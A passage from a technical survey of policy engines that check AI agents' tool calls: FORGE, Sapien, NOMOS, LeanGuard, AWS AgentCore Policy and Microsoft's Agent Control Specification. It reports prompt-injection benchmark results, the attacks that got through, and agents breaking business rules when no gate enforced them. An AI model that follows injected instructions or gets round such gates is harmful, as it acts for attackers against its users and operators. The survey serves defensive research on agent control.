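| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 81.0% | 76% | 68% |
| Average | 74.7% | 81.5% | 58.0% | 67.3% |

The average gain comes entirely from tasks where FORGE blocked something. Across the three models, there were 33 such model-task pairs, and their success rate rose from 38.6% to 69.7%. On the other 117 pairs, the success rate was 84.8% with and without FORGE.

This also helps explain Gemini's fall. FORGE blocked Gemini's calls on only two of the 50 tasks, and success on those two rose. The drop was on tasks where FORGE blocked nothing, so it is probably due to chance. Chance also inflates the gain for GPT-5.2, which got 14 more tasks right in all four trials, because FORGE blocked nothing on four of those tasks.

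GPT-5.2 also gained about ten points from the simpler airline gates. In retail, where the tools already reject many forbidden requests, FORGE raised the average only from 86.3% to 87.4%. These three models are no longer the strongest available, and newer agents may break fewer rules even without enforcement.

Success rates can understate the benefit of the rules. The retail policy requires the agent to verify the customer's identity before looking up products. Without FORGE, agents broke this rule in 17 trials, and the benchmark gave a full score to 13 of them because the final database was correct.

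Some of the airline rules are looser than the policy. One requires the customer's confirmation before the agent changes a booking, but a "yes" anywhere earlier in the conversation satisfies it, even if the customer was agreeing to something else. PolicyGuard's second LLM, which reads the whole conversation, could in principle catch this.

MALADE is a system of five agents that assesses whether a type of drug causes a particular health problem. Its rules require an agent to register for approval before it queries the US drug regulator's database. In 15 trials with GPT-4.1, agents made 40 unauthorised queries without FORGE and none with it. All 15 answers were correct either way. The approval was something of a formality, because FORGE's refusal message instructed the agent to keep calling the registration tool until it granted approval. The experiment therefore shows that FORGE can enforce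 the order of steps across several agents, but it gives little evidence about whether anyone reviewed the requests.

The checks are fast. With 32 agents running at once on airline tasks, the median decision took 0.72 milliseconds, including communication with the agent's program. But blocked agents have to try again, which takes longer. The average MALADE trial went from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds.

### AgentDojo: fewer attacks, fewer finished tasks

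AgentDojo tests whether an agent can do ordinary tasks while attackers' instructions appear in the tool results it reads. Its 97 tasks involve simulated banking, Slack, travel and office accounts. The benchmark pairs these with attackers' goals, such as booking the most expensive hotel in Paris, to make 949 attack cases. It scores the user's task and the attacker's goal separately.

Palumbo and colleagues ran the whole benchmark five times with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and compared two sets of rules in FORGE. The information-flow rules forbid any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted material, and they also restrict where confidential data may go. The provenance rules look at the individual arguments of a call:

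- If untrusted material may have influenced an outgoing message, its destination must come from the user's request or a trusted record.
- The user must have asked for that kind of action, such as a deletion.
- The target must be one that the user named or described. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the rule finds the largest file in the listing and compares it with the agent's choice.

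The last rule needed a second version because an agent could correctly delete the largest file, list the files again, and then delete the new largest file. The researchers therefore added a rule that blocks the deletion if a different file was the largest in any listing in the agent's history.

In every row of this table, the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is a simple defence built into AgentDojo:

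| Extra defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks scored as successful | Attacks that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| An LLM picks the permitted tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, information-flow rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| FORGE, provenance rules | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The last two columns differ because AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful if the agent attempts the forbidden calls, even when FORGE blocks them. With the provenance rules, only 10 of 4,745 attacks took effect. All 10 were attempts to make the agent recommend a certain hotel in its final answer. FORGE couldn't stop them because it checks tool calls, not the text of the answer.

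The information-flow rules, which are among the stricter policies that Schneider described, stop nearly every attack but also prevent the agent from finishing most of its work, since many tasks involve reading something from outside. Checking individual arguments lets the agent finish about half of the tasks it had lost.

Even so, the provenance rules reduce how often the agent finishes legitimate tasks. They blocked at least one call in 151 of the 485 runs without an attack, and the agent finished only 36 of those 151. In the runs with no block, it succeeded about 80% of the time, close to its rate without FORGE, so most of the shortfall seems to come from blocks on legitimate work.

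Choosing permitted tools in advance looks like a better tradeoff in this table. It lets through 3.1% of attacks, but the agent completes 11 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks. Its weakness is attacks that need only the tools the user's task needs. For example, if the task requires sending an email, the agent can send any email, including one an attacker asks for.

The test used one standard AgentDojo attack, and the attacker didn't adapt to the rules. An adaptive attacker could have exploited at least one gap. Without the repeated request, three hotel bookings for the attacker went through, because the user had asked for a hotel on the same dates and the rules didn't check the price limit.

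### Sapien: a new policy for each task

FORGE's rules stay the same whatever the user asks. This suits a shop, but a personal assistant may need to make a payment in one task and have no reason to make one in the next. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a Google system in which an LLM writes a new policy for each request. The LLM receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so injected text normally can't influence the policy.

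A Sapien policy describes the permitted sequences of calls as a regular expression. Ordinary regular expressions describe patterns of characters. Sapien's describe patterns of tool calls, and they can also store results and compare later arguments with them. For the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", a policy might be:

```
list_transactions@past .
send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(is_sender), amount=PREDICATE(was_received))
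```

The dot means "then", and `@past` stores the list of transactions. The two predicates are short Python functions, also written by the LLM, which check the recipient and the amount against that list. The agent can't pay before it has read the list, and it can't pay anyone who isn't on it. But if the functions check the two values separately, the agent could still pay one sender the amount that another had sent.

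Sapien turns the expression into an automaton much like Schneider's and tracks the agent's position in it. A call can sometimes fit several positions. For example, if a task involves finding two emails, the first search could be for either, so Sapien keeps both possibilities until a later call rules one out.

For some tasks, Sapien can't write the full policy at the start. If the user says "do the tasks on my to-do list", Sapien permits the agent to fetch the list, then writes the rest of the policy once the list has arrived. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore add permissions, but the user has in effect made the list part of their instructions.

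On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy, across four models from Google and Anthropic. This loss is much smaller than FORGE's, but the models were newer and the agents could read their policy in advance.

Tiffany and colleagues measured security by assuming that an attacker fully controls the agent, then looking for any permitted sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. By this standard, Sapien blocked 93% to 95% of AgentDojo attacks, and a list of permitted tools blocked 83% to 87%. FORGE's attack success rate of 0.9% isn't comparable because it includes the resistance of a real model that resisted most attacks by itself, which Sapien's test excludes.

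The researchers also used Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks with over 600 tools, and wrote attacks that use the same tools as the user's task. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien blocked 65% of these attacks and the tool list blocked 32%. This suggests that AgentDojo results overstate how well tool lists would work against an attacker who chooses goals to fit the task.

Most attacks that Sapien missed were in the content of a message or file. A policy can specify the recipient of an email but can't easily define an honest summary. Sapien can use an LLM to judge such content, but under the security test's assumptions, an attacker could fool that LLM.

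Writing the policy took between 43 and 100 seconds per AgentDojo task, longer than many of the tasks themselves. Checking a call against the finished policy took less than a millisecond unless the check involved an LLM.

Sapien would be a poor choice for the refund rule. It treats the user's request as legitimate and restricts the agent to carrying it out, so a customer who asked for $450 could get a policy that permits a $450 refund.

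### When a language model writes the rules

Sapien's policies sometimes failed because the LLM's assumptions about the data were wrong. One policy required a hotel's name to match "London Luxury Hotel" from the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

Palumbo and colleagues examined such mistakes in more detail by having an LLM translate the airline policy into Datalog. Their process splits the policy into numbered requirements and links each rule to one of them. An LLM that hasn't seen the original wording then describes each rule in English, so that differences between the rule and the policy are easier to spot. The process then revises the rules until their results match an LLM judge's decisions on a set of recorded tool calls.

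They ran the whole process five times and tested each set of rules in 15 conversations, using three tasks not used in the translation. The hand-written rules succeeded in all 15. Two of the translated sets did too, and the other three succeeded in 14, 13 and 10.

Seven of the eight failures were on one task, in which the rules blocked a legitimate cancellation. Under the airline's policy, the reason for cancelling matters only if the customer is relying on travel insurance. The translated rules required an acceptable reason for every cancellation, or a confirmation in the customer's latest message.

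The comparison with the LLM judge couldn't have revealed this, because all three attempted cancellations in the recorded calls broke the policy. A rule that blocked every cancellation would have matched the judge's verdict each time.

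## NOMOS and LeanGuard: turning written policies into rules that can be checked in advance

τ²-bench's retail policy requires the agent to verify the customer's identity at the start of a conversation. A human employee would look up the customer's email address to do this. But when an LLM turned the sentence into a rule, as *NOMOS* reports, the rule blocked every tool until verification was complete, including the two lookup tools that perform it. An agent under this rule could never help anyone. A rule engine has no judgement, so it executes a mistranslated rule exactly as written. FORGE's translated rules blocked a legitimate airline cancellation for the same reason.

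### Three routes from prose to code

A programmer can write each rule by hand, as Reddy and colleagues did with their airline gates, but this is slow and often covers only part of a policy. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a medical-records agent with a policy of 88 rules, of which an earlier team had hand-coded 23.

An LLM can translate the whole document into code, and tests can then catch some of its mistakes. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* to build ToolGuard, whose checks blocked so many airline calls in PolicyGuard's comparison. According to *NOMOS*, an LLM writes examples of compliant and forbidden behaviour, and the pipeline regenerates the code until it passes tests based on them. If the LLM misreads the policy, its examples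 may well contain the same mistake.

The third approach adds formal checks. *VeriGuard* (2025) generates a policy function and conditions it must satisfy, then proves that the function satisfies them. The function and conditions both come from the same written request, so they too can contain the same misreading of it.

Mondl and colleagues have an LLM write rules in Cedar, a policy language with a formally verified engine. Software rejects invalid syntax, unknown fields, contradictions and rules that can never apply, and a second LLM judges whether the meaning is right. On recordings of ordinary medical tasks, the rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. They treat this as a sign of good coverage, which it may be, since the policy requires confirmation before any change. But a rule banning all changes would score just as well, and they did not measure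 how much useful work the agent could still do.

### From a policy document to a gate

NOMOS, released in October 2026, uses much lighter checks. Its compiler works in four steps:

1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. An LLM turns each clause into candidate rules. It doesn't write code. It picks a condition from a fixed list, such as "the user has not confirmed", and names the tools that the condition should block. It does this five times.
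3. Static verification compares each candidate with the tools' names and parameters, and repairs or rejects the defective ones. This step uses no LLM and no theorem prover.
4. Candidates that win a majority vote across the five attempts become rules. Each rule keeps a copy of the sentence it came from.

For each domain, people still have to write the list of conditions and the code that evaluates them. The fixed list also stopped the LLM from reversing rules, a serious error it sometimes made when it could write them freely. The reversed rules blocked exactly the case that was permitted.

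Static verification found these defects in the candidates for two τ²-bench domains:

| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers all tools and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| The condition reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the domain could ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
| The rule demands confirmation for merely reading data | 5 | 0 |
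| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |

After the vote and the merging of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. When the researchers compiled another set of candidates without the checks, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function. A more powerful model made two of the same kinds of mistake, so the checks are still necessary with a better translator.

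A defective rule can also block too little. For AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the compiler gave some tools a condition that reads an argument called `recipient`, which those tools don't have. The condition was therefore never true, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. A further check detected the mismatch and substituted a broader condition, which stopped all 15. But the broader condition also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 57% to 14%, because Slack users often ask the agent to message people or open links that it has to find by reading.

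The checks mostly examine one rule at a time, so they can miss problems between rules. For example, two rules can each block the tool that would satisfy the other, and NOMOS will load both without flagging the conflict.

### Which facts count

When the agent proposes a call, the NOMOS gate evaluates the rules using only fields in real tool results and the user's own messages, never the agent's claims. If injected text convinces the agent that the user has approved a transfer, that belief has no effect on the gate. A user's "yes" covers only one change, so the agent has to ask again before retrying a failed call.

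This isn't enough for call D, where the customer writes that a manager has approved $450, because the customer is the user, and the user is one of the two accepted sources. The shop needs a condition that accepts approvals only from a database lookup.

If there is no record of whether a refund was approved, a NOMOS precondition ("block until a manager has approved") stops the call, whereas a prohibition ("block if the refund is unapproved") lets it through. The compiler therefore prefers preconditions for approvals and confirmations.

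### Replaying old conversations

A rule can pass every structural check and still be wrong. One telecom policy tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before it sends a payment request. The LLM turned this into a rule that blocks payment requests when the bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send them.

NOMOS looks for such mistakes by replaying recorded conversations in which an unguarded agent completed its task. It flags any rule that would have refused at least 90% of the calls to some tool in those conversations. The telecom rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. This test requires almost no resources, but it can detect only rules that refuse too much. It misses rules that are too lenient because they refuse few calls.

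### What NOMOS achieved, and a mistake that two rule sets shared

The researchers tested the compiled rules with a small open model, Gemma 4 26B, as the agent. To avoid grading the rules against themselves, they counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules:

| Domain and agent | Calls that changed data | Violations among them | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gate | 353 | 234 (66.3%) | 39.2% |
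| Airline, NOMOS | 116 | 3 (2.6%) | 47.6% |
| Retail, no gate | 611 | 188 (30.8%) | 52.4% |
| Retail, NOMOS | 582 | 40 (6.9%) | 50.2% |

The first figure depends on how one reads the policy's confirmation clause. If one "yes" can cover several changes the agent announced together, the unguarded airline rate falls to 36.8%, still far above 2.6%. The changes in tasks completed could be due to chance, although the airline agent's gain in consistency over two to four attempts was significant. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 broke two requirements that the compiler had produced no rule for.

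The most instructive error came from the policy sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". The compiler attached this rule to the tool that changes flights, but the same tool also changes the cabin, and the policy elsewhere lets basic-economy passengers upgrade. The gate therefore refused legitimate upgrades. Comparing the compiled airline rules with hand-written ones did not reveal the error, because the person who wrote the latter had made the same mistake. The hand-written rules agreed with all 228 refusals that the compiled rules made on recorded calls, giving an apparent precision of 100%. The *NOMOS* researchers found the error only after they had another LLM review a sample of refusals and checked the disputed cases against the transcripts.

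### LeanGuard: a policy as a Lean program

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) expresses the policy itself in Lean 4, the language that Agenra uses for its proofs. A LeanGuard policy has three kinds of rule. A permit authorises a class of calls, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid prohibits a call. Rules can refer to the past through three operators, which check whether something was true at the previous relevant event, happened at least once, or has held since some earlier event. The policy's author can limit each operator to one customer or one order.

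Before a call runs, ordinary software called an adapter reads the current state from the database and passes the facts to the policy. LeanGuard allows the call if and only if

(some permit holds) and (every applicable requirement holds) and (no forbid holds) and (evaluation produced no error).

The last condition makes the check fail-closed. Without it, a rule that contains "not" could permit an action because an approval record is missing.

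The central theorem is that every call LeanGuard allows satisfies the policy, as defined in a separate mathematical semantics for statements about time. Lean checks the proof when the developer builds the policy, so no proof has to be checked during a conversation. The theorem covers the decision procedure and, like FORGE's guarantee, assumes correct facts and complete mediation.

LeanGuard also records an allowed call before the tool runs, and treats any quota the call needs as used until the outcome is known. A refund rule that included these pending amounts would stop an agent from issuing a second $150 refund while the first was still processing.

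For τ²-bench, an LLM drafted the policies and people corrected them, producing 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. The proofs can't detect errors made in this step.

### Two responses to a denial

When LeanGuard blocks a call, it can return the rule that failed and a hint such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". The agent then has to correct the call itself. Across the five models tested, this feedback reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719 compared with a bare refusal, and increased the number of denied actions that agents later carried out properly from 34 to 48.

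The other response is a proved repair, in which Lean tries up to 32 small changes to the call and returns the first version it can prove the policy allows. In the researchers' example, an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more. Lean can reduce the 70 to 40 if the task permits a smaller amount.

The proof shows only that the new call is allowed. For call C, the second $150 refund, a repair could reduce the amount to $50, which a shop would probably not want. The developer has to state which changes preserve the customer's intention.

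Sankar and colleagues tested repair only on recorded denials, so no agent received a repaired call. Of 252 denials caused by a wrong argument, Lean found a provable repair for 88, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Most of these repairs redirected a refund to the payment method used for the order. Agents that later made the same correction themselves completed 16 of 22 tasks, which suggests at least some of the repairs would have been useful.

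### What LeanGuard stopped

The main test used 278 τ²-bench tasks and five Qwen models, with between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters:

| Result across all five models | No guard | LeanGuard, bare refusal | LeanGuard, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that ran | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Runs in which an LLM judge found a violation | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

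The zeros follow from LeanGuard's design, since it runs only what its policy allows. The 33 forbidden calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 runs, which is few compared with NOMOS's 234 airline violations. Much of the difference comes from how the two papers counted violations. Many of NOMOS's were changes made without the customer's confirmation, and LeanGuard's researchers couldn't check confirmations in the unguarded recordings. When LeanGuard was running, it stopped 338 changes because they lacked confirmation.

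With feedback, the average drop in completed tasks is small enough that it could be due to chance, but the completion rate in retail fell from 73.9% to 66.0%. One possible cause is a rule that lets the agent modify each order only once, which is stricter than the benchmark's policy. That rule accounted for 158 of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped.

The judge still found violations in 88 runs with feedback. Some were mistakes the judge made because it couldn't read the database. Others broke real requirements that were missing from the Lean policy, including a limit on the total mobile data a customer can add, which is the same kind of rule as the shop's limit on total refunds.

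On DTap, a benchmark for prompt injection, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the test policy gave agents read-only access, so the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely change anything, the completion rate stayed at 75%.

### The refund rule, translated twice

The shop's rule is that a manager must approve refunds totalling more than $200 on one order. Here are two translations in simplified Lean:

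```
def perOrder (c : Call) : Bool :=
  c.refundedSoFar + c.amount ≤ 200 || c.approved

def perCall (c : Call) : Bool :=
  c.amount ≤ 200 || c.approved
```

`perOrder` is correct. `perCall` leaves out the word "totalling" and limits each refund separately. Both allow call A and block calls B and D, and neither checks call E, which goes through another tool. They differ only on call C, which `perOrder` blocks because it counts the earlier refund, and `perCall` allows.

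Most of the checks in this section would accept the wrong version:

| Check | Does it expose `perCall`? |
|---|---|
| Lean compiles the definition | No |
| Proof that LeanGuard follows its policy | No, because it follows the wrong rule faithfully |
| NOMOS's structural checks | No, because the tool and its `amount` argument exist |
| Search for contradictions | No |
| Coverage check | No, because the refund clause has a rule |
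| Replay of old conversations | No, because the rule refuses too little |
| Tests on calls A, B and D | No |
| Test on call C | Yes |
| Translation back into English | Probably |
| Proof that unapproved refunds on an order never exceed $200 in total | Yes |

To attempt the last proof, suppose that no approval exists and the agent makes refunds of *v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*ₙ on one order. The property is

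*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ ≤ 200.

This property always holds with `perOrder`, because the rule tests the new total before every refund. The proof fails with `perCall`, and two refunds of $150 are a counterexample. But somebody has to state the property first. A programmer who believed the limit applied to single refunds would instead prove that no unapproved refund exceeds $200.

Translating the rule back into English is more likely to help someone who doesn't suspect anything. `perCall` becomes "A manager must approve any refund above $200", and a careful reader can notice that the order total is missing. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) measured how well an LLM notices such errors in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*. They made 120 correct access rules too broad, for instance by granting access to a patient's whole record where the policy mentioned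 only an ID number. Structural tests caught 11 of the errors, while an LLM that compared each rule, rewritten in English, with its source sentence caught 109.

On their system's own translations of 714 sentences, this comparison and a few simple code checks found 26 of 31 real errors and sent about one sentence in ten to a person. Three of the five missed errors were lost conditions, which are similar to the loss of "totalling". Their system could not have represented either version of the refund rule, because its rule format cannot express quantities.

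Other judges do much worse. In *FOL-Proof* (2026), two models that directly judged translations into logic rejected only 4.8% and 10.5% of the wrong ones. Stricter methods that translated the logic back rejected almost everything, including correct translations. A shop would need to test its own judge on deliberately broken rules, such as `perCall`, before relying on it.

### What is proved

Static checks can show that rules are free of particular defects and contradictions, and a coverage check can show that each listed requirement has at least one rule. Palumbo and colleagues point out, however, that the translation from written policy to rules is not guaranteed to be correct. LeanGuard's theorem shows that every call it allows conforms to the formal policy, provided that the facts it uses are correct and every call is checked.

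None of this proves that the rule expresses what its writers intended. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes a standard for this: the written and formal policies must give the same decision in every situation the system can reach. It adds that nobody can check this directly, because the written policy is ambiguous. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* also lists proving the translation correct as an open problem.

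Better models reduce the number of errors. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5.2 translate 227 mathematical statements into Lean. Human reviewers found that at least 54 of the 198 translations that compiled had the wrong meaning. When the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translated the same statements, an LLM judge rejected 54 of the compiled outputs. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed those 54 and found only four translation errors, but Opus was partly reviewing its own translations.

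However, a shop's policy is usually less precise than a mathematical statement. For example, the refund rule leaves open whether failed refunds count towards the limit. Until the shop decides, even a perfect translator has to guess, and Lean will accept either interpretation.

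## AgentCore Policy and the Agent Control Specification: rule engines in commercial use

A shop that has decided what its refund rule means can enforce it with a ready-made engine. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells one called Policy as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. Policy became generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). On 2 June, Microsoft (2026) announced the Agent Control Specification (ACS), an open-source rule format with an engine that developers run themselves.

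Nearly all the published information about AgentCore Policy and the Agent Control Specification comes from their makers and describes how they are meant to work. No one seems to have independently measured how many forbidden actions either one misses or how many permitted ones it blocks.

### A gateway that denies by default

The AgentCore gateway is a server between an agent and its tools. It checks each tool call against the policy engine's rules and forwards the call only if the engine allows it. Developers can write the rules in Cedar, AWS's open-source language for access control.

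Each Cedar rule either permits or forbids something. It specifies a principal (who is acting), an action (here, a tool) and a resource (the gateway), and can add conditions. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the procedure for combining rules:

1. If any forbid rule matches the call, the engine denies it.
2. Otherwise, if at least one permit rule matches, the engine allows it.
3. If no rule matches, the engine denies it.

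The third step is to deny by default. AgentCore blocks a tool until someone writes a rule permitting it, whereas AgentSpec lets a tool run if no rule mentions it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the gateway also omits from the list it gives the agent any tool that the rules would always deny.

The refund rule could look like this, with the gateway's name shortened and all amounts in whole dollars:

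```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
);

forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when { context.input.refundedSoFar + context.input.amount > 200 }
unless { context.input.approved };
```

The first rule permits refunds, and the second forbids those that break the limit. Call A passes, but calls B and C fail, with totals of $450 and $300, and call D fails as long as `approved` is false. Neither rule matches call E, which uses the general payment tool. The gateway would deny it by default, but a shop that has such a tool presumably permits it for other payments.

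### Where the facts for call C come from

The engine needs the order's earlier refunds to block call C, but it doesn't look them up. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a Cedar rule in AgentCore can use the tool's arguments and the caller's identity, and other AWS pages show rules that also use the current time. So `refundedSoFar` and `approved` have to be arguments of `issue_refund`.

| Fact | Where the rule gets it | Who sets it |
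|---|---|---|
| New amount | Tool argument | The model |
| Earlier refunds on the order | Tool argument | The model, unless other software overwrites it |
| Manager's approval | Tool argument | The model, unless other software overwrites it |
| Caller's role | Login token | The login system |

If last week's refund isn't in the model's context, the model may fill in 0 for `refundedSoFar`, which lets call C pass. The customer's claim in call D may lead the model to set `approved` to true. The shop's software therefore has to replace both arguments with values from the database before the call reaches the gateway.

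The caller's role is more reliable because it comes from the login token, which the model can't change. The shop could let only callers with the role "manager" exceed the limit. Managers would then issue large refunds under their own login.

AWS has since released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar for rules that depend on earlier calls. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a Dogwood rule can add up the refunds on an order, but only within one session and over at most 24 hours. The shop therefore still needs its database to catch a refund from last week. The calling software chooses the session ID, so if it starts a new session for each chat, a customer can reset the total by opening another chat. Adding or changing a rule that depends on earlier calls also ends the open sessions, and their replacements start with an empty history.

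Spending limits can also fail when an agent makes several calls at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes AWS's example of an agent that sends three $2,000 transfers simultaneously, with a total cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests blocks the third.

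One pattern in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* appears to have the same weakness. It limits each approval to one transfer by checking that no transfer has completed since the approval. If an agent sent two transfers together, neither would have completed when the engine checked the other, so both could pass.

### What is proved about Cedar, and what its analysis can find

*How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes a model of Cedar written in Lean, with computer-checked proofs of properties such as these:

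- If any forbid rule matches, the engine denies the request.
- If the engine allows a request, some permit rule matched it.
- If the validator accepts a rule, evaluating it never causes a type error, such as adding a number to a word.
- Evaluation always finishes.

The proofs apply to the Lean model, not to the separate Rust version of the engine. Cedar's developers run both versions on the same test inputs and compare the results. This can find disagreements, but it doesn't prove that there are none.

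A separate tool, Cedar Analysis, checks a particular set of rules for logical mistakes by turning them into mathematical formulas. It can find a rule that never allows anything, for instance because it requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum". It can also find a permit that a forbid cancels out. After an edit, it determines whether the new rules allow more than the old ones. If the shop raised its limit from $200 to $250, the tool would mark refunds as "more permissive". It can't analyse Dogwood's conditions on earlier calls.

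AgentCore can also translate ordinary English into Cedar, much as Mondl and colleagues did. An LLM writes the rule, the validator and Cedar Analysis find mistakes, and the LLM corrects them. AWS says this makes the generated rules significantly more accurate, but gives no figures.

These checks would accept a Cedar version of `perCall`, the translation that left out "totalling". One of AWS's examples contains a milder translation mistake. The English requirement allows refunds of "$500 or less", but the Cedar rule tests for `amount < 500`, so it denies a refund of exactly $500.

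### Microsoft's eight checkpoints

With ACS, the program that runs the agent, called the host, asks the rule engine for a verdict at up to eight points:

| Point | What the shop could check there |
|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Is the agent using the approved configuration? |
| `input` | Does the customer's message contain a card number? |
| `pre_model_call` | Is another customer's data about to reach the model? |
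| `post_model_call` | Is the model's reply safe for the host to act on? |
| `pre_tool_call` | Would this refund break the limit? |
| `post_tool_call` | Does the tracking page contain injected instructions? |
| `output` | Does the final reply promise a refund that nobody approved? |
| `agent_shutdown` | Does the session's log have everything an auditor needs? |

At each point, the engine receives an input in a standard format. The input contains the name of the point, the item to check, details of any tool involved, and annotations, which are results from classifiers and other services. It also contains a snapshot of whatever else the host supplies, such as the user's role or earlier tool calls.

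The engine keeps no state between calls, so for call C the host has to include the order's refund total in the snapshot. The host can read the total directly from the database instead of having the model supply it as an argument.

Microsoft's examples use Rego, the rule language of a general-purpose engine called Open Policy Agent. tianpan.co's *Policy-as-Code for Agents* (2026) compares Rego to Datalog, the language that FORGE uses, and warns that rules that are simple in English can take real effort to write. The refund rule could look like this:

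```
package refunds
import rego.v1

default verdict := {"decision": "deny", "reason": "missing_facts"}

total := input.snapshot.refunded_so_far + input.policy_target.value.amount
approved if input.snapshot.approved_total >= total

verdict := {"decision": "allow"} if total <= 200
verdict := {"decision": "allow"} if {
  total > 200
  approved
}
verdict := {"decision": "escalate", "reason": "approval_required"} if {
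  total > 200
  not approved
}
```

If the host forgets to supply `refunded_so_far`, then `total` has no value, none of the last three rules applies, and the default denies the refund. If the host mistakenly supplies 0, call C passes.

The original specification has four verdicts:

- "Allow" lets the action go ahead.
- "Warn" also lets it go ahead, but records or displays a warning.
- "Deny" blocks it.
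- "Escalate" sends it to an approver.

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, which documents the version in its agent toolkit, adds a fifth verdict, "transform". This verdict replaces the item, for example with a reply that leaves out a card number. This version is still in public preview, so details may change.

For calls B, C and D, the Rego rule returns "escalate" so that a manager can approve the refund. If no approver is available, the host must block the action. A "warn" verdict would not stop the shop from paying out the money.

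ACS is fail-closed, unlike the airline gates, but the host must request each verdict and enforce it. If a programmer forgets the `pre_tool_call` check, refunds are unprotected even if the Rego rule is correct. AgentCore's gateway enforces its own decisions, though only on calls that pass through it.

### A classifier's score inside a rule

Neither Cedar nor Rego can detect a threat or an injected instruction in a message, so both products let a rule use the result of a model that can. In ACS, the host can run a classifier, an LLM or another service and add the result to the annotations. AgentCore rules have been able to use Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's set of checks for harmful content, prompt attacks and sensitive information, since 17 June 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). Each check returns a score from 0 to 1, which the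 rule compares with a threshold.

The comparison is deterministic but the score may vary, so Microsoft promises the same verdict only if the classifiers and other services also return the same outputs.

Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, tested a rule that forbids messages with a violence score above 0.2. On a gateway to language models, the rule blocked the same Japanese threat three times out of four. Jinno suspects that the score was fluctuating around the threshold. The test used too few messages to establish an error rate, but it shows that a fixed rule can give different decisions on the same message.

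The effect of a wrong classifier score depends on the kind of rule that uses it. In a forbid rule, a wrong score can block a permitted refund or fail to block a suspicious one, but it can't override the refund limit. If the shop instead permitted refunds above $200 whenever the prompt-attack score was low, an incorrectly low score could release the money.

When AgentCore can't evaluate a guardrail, it denies the request, which is safe but can cause false blocks. Jinno wrote one rule to cover two model providers, and AgentCore blocked every request to one of them, including harmless ones, because it couldn't find a field that the guardrail needed. Splitting the rule in two solved the problem. AgentCore can also check a tool's output and withhold it, but this doesn't undo actions the tool has already taken, such as issuing a refund.

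Developers can test a rule in log-only mode, where AgentCore records what the rule would have done but doesn't enforce it. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* recommends collecting scores from days or weeks of real traffic before choosing a threshold. One metric counts the decisions the new rule would have changed. If the count stays at zero, enforcing the rule is unlikely to disrupt current traffic, but the rule may also not be catching anything.

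### What a log needs for a replay

Suppose the customer in call B complains that the shop refused a $450 refund. As with FORGE, an auditor can replay the decision from the saved rules and facts. A log entry that makes this possible might look like this:

```
{
  "time": "2026-12-05T10:14:07Z",
  "caller": "customer-3310",
  "call": {"tool": "issue_refund", "order": "A-1042",
           "amount": 450, "account": "card-77"},
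  "facts": {
    "refunded_so_far": {"value": 0, "source": "refunds_db"},
    "approved_total": {"value": 0, "source": "approvals_db"}
  },
  "rules": {"name": "refunds", "version": 12, "fingerprint": "9f3c…"},
  "engine_version": "2.4",
  "scores": [{"check": "prompt_attack", "model": "guard-3",
              "score": 0.07, "threshold": 0.4}],
  "verdict": "escalate",
  "reason": "approval_required",
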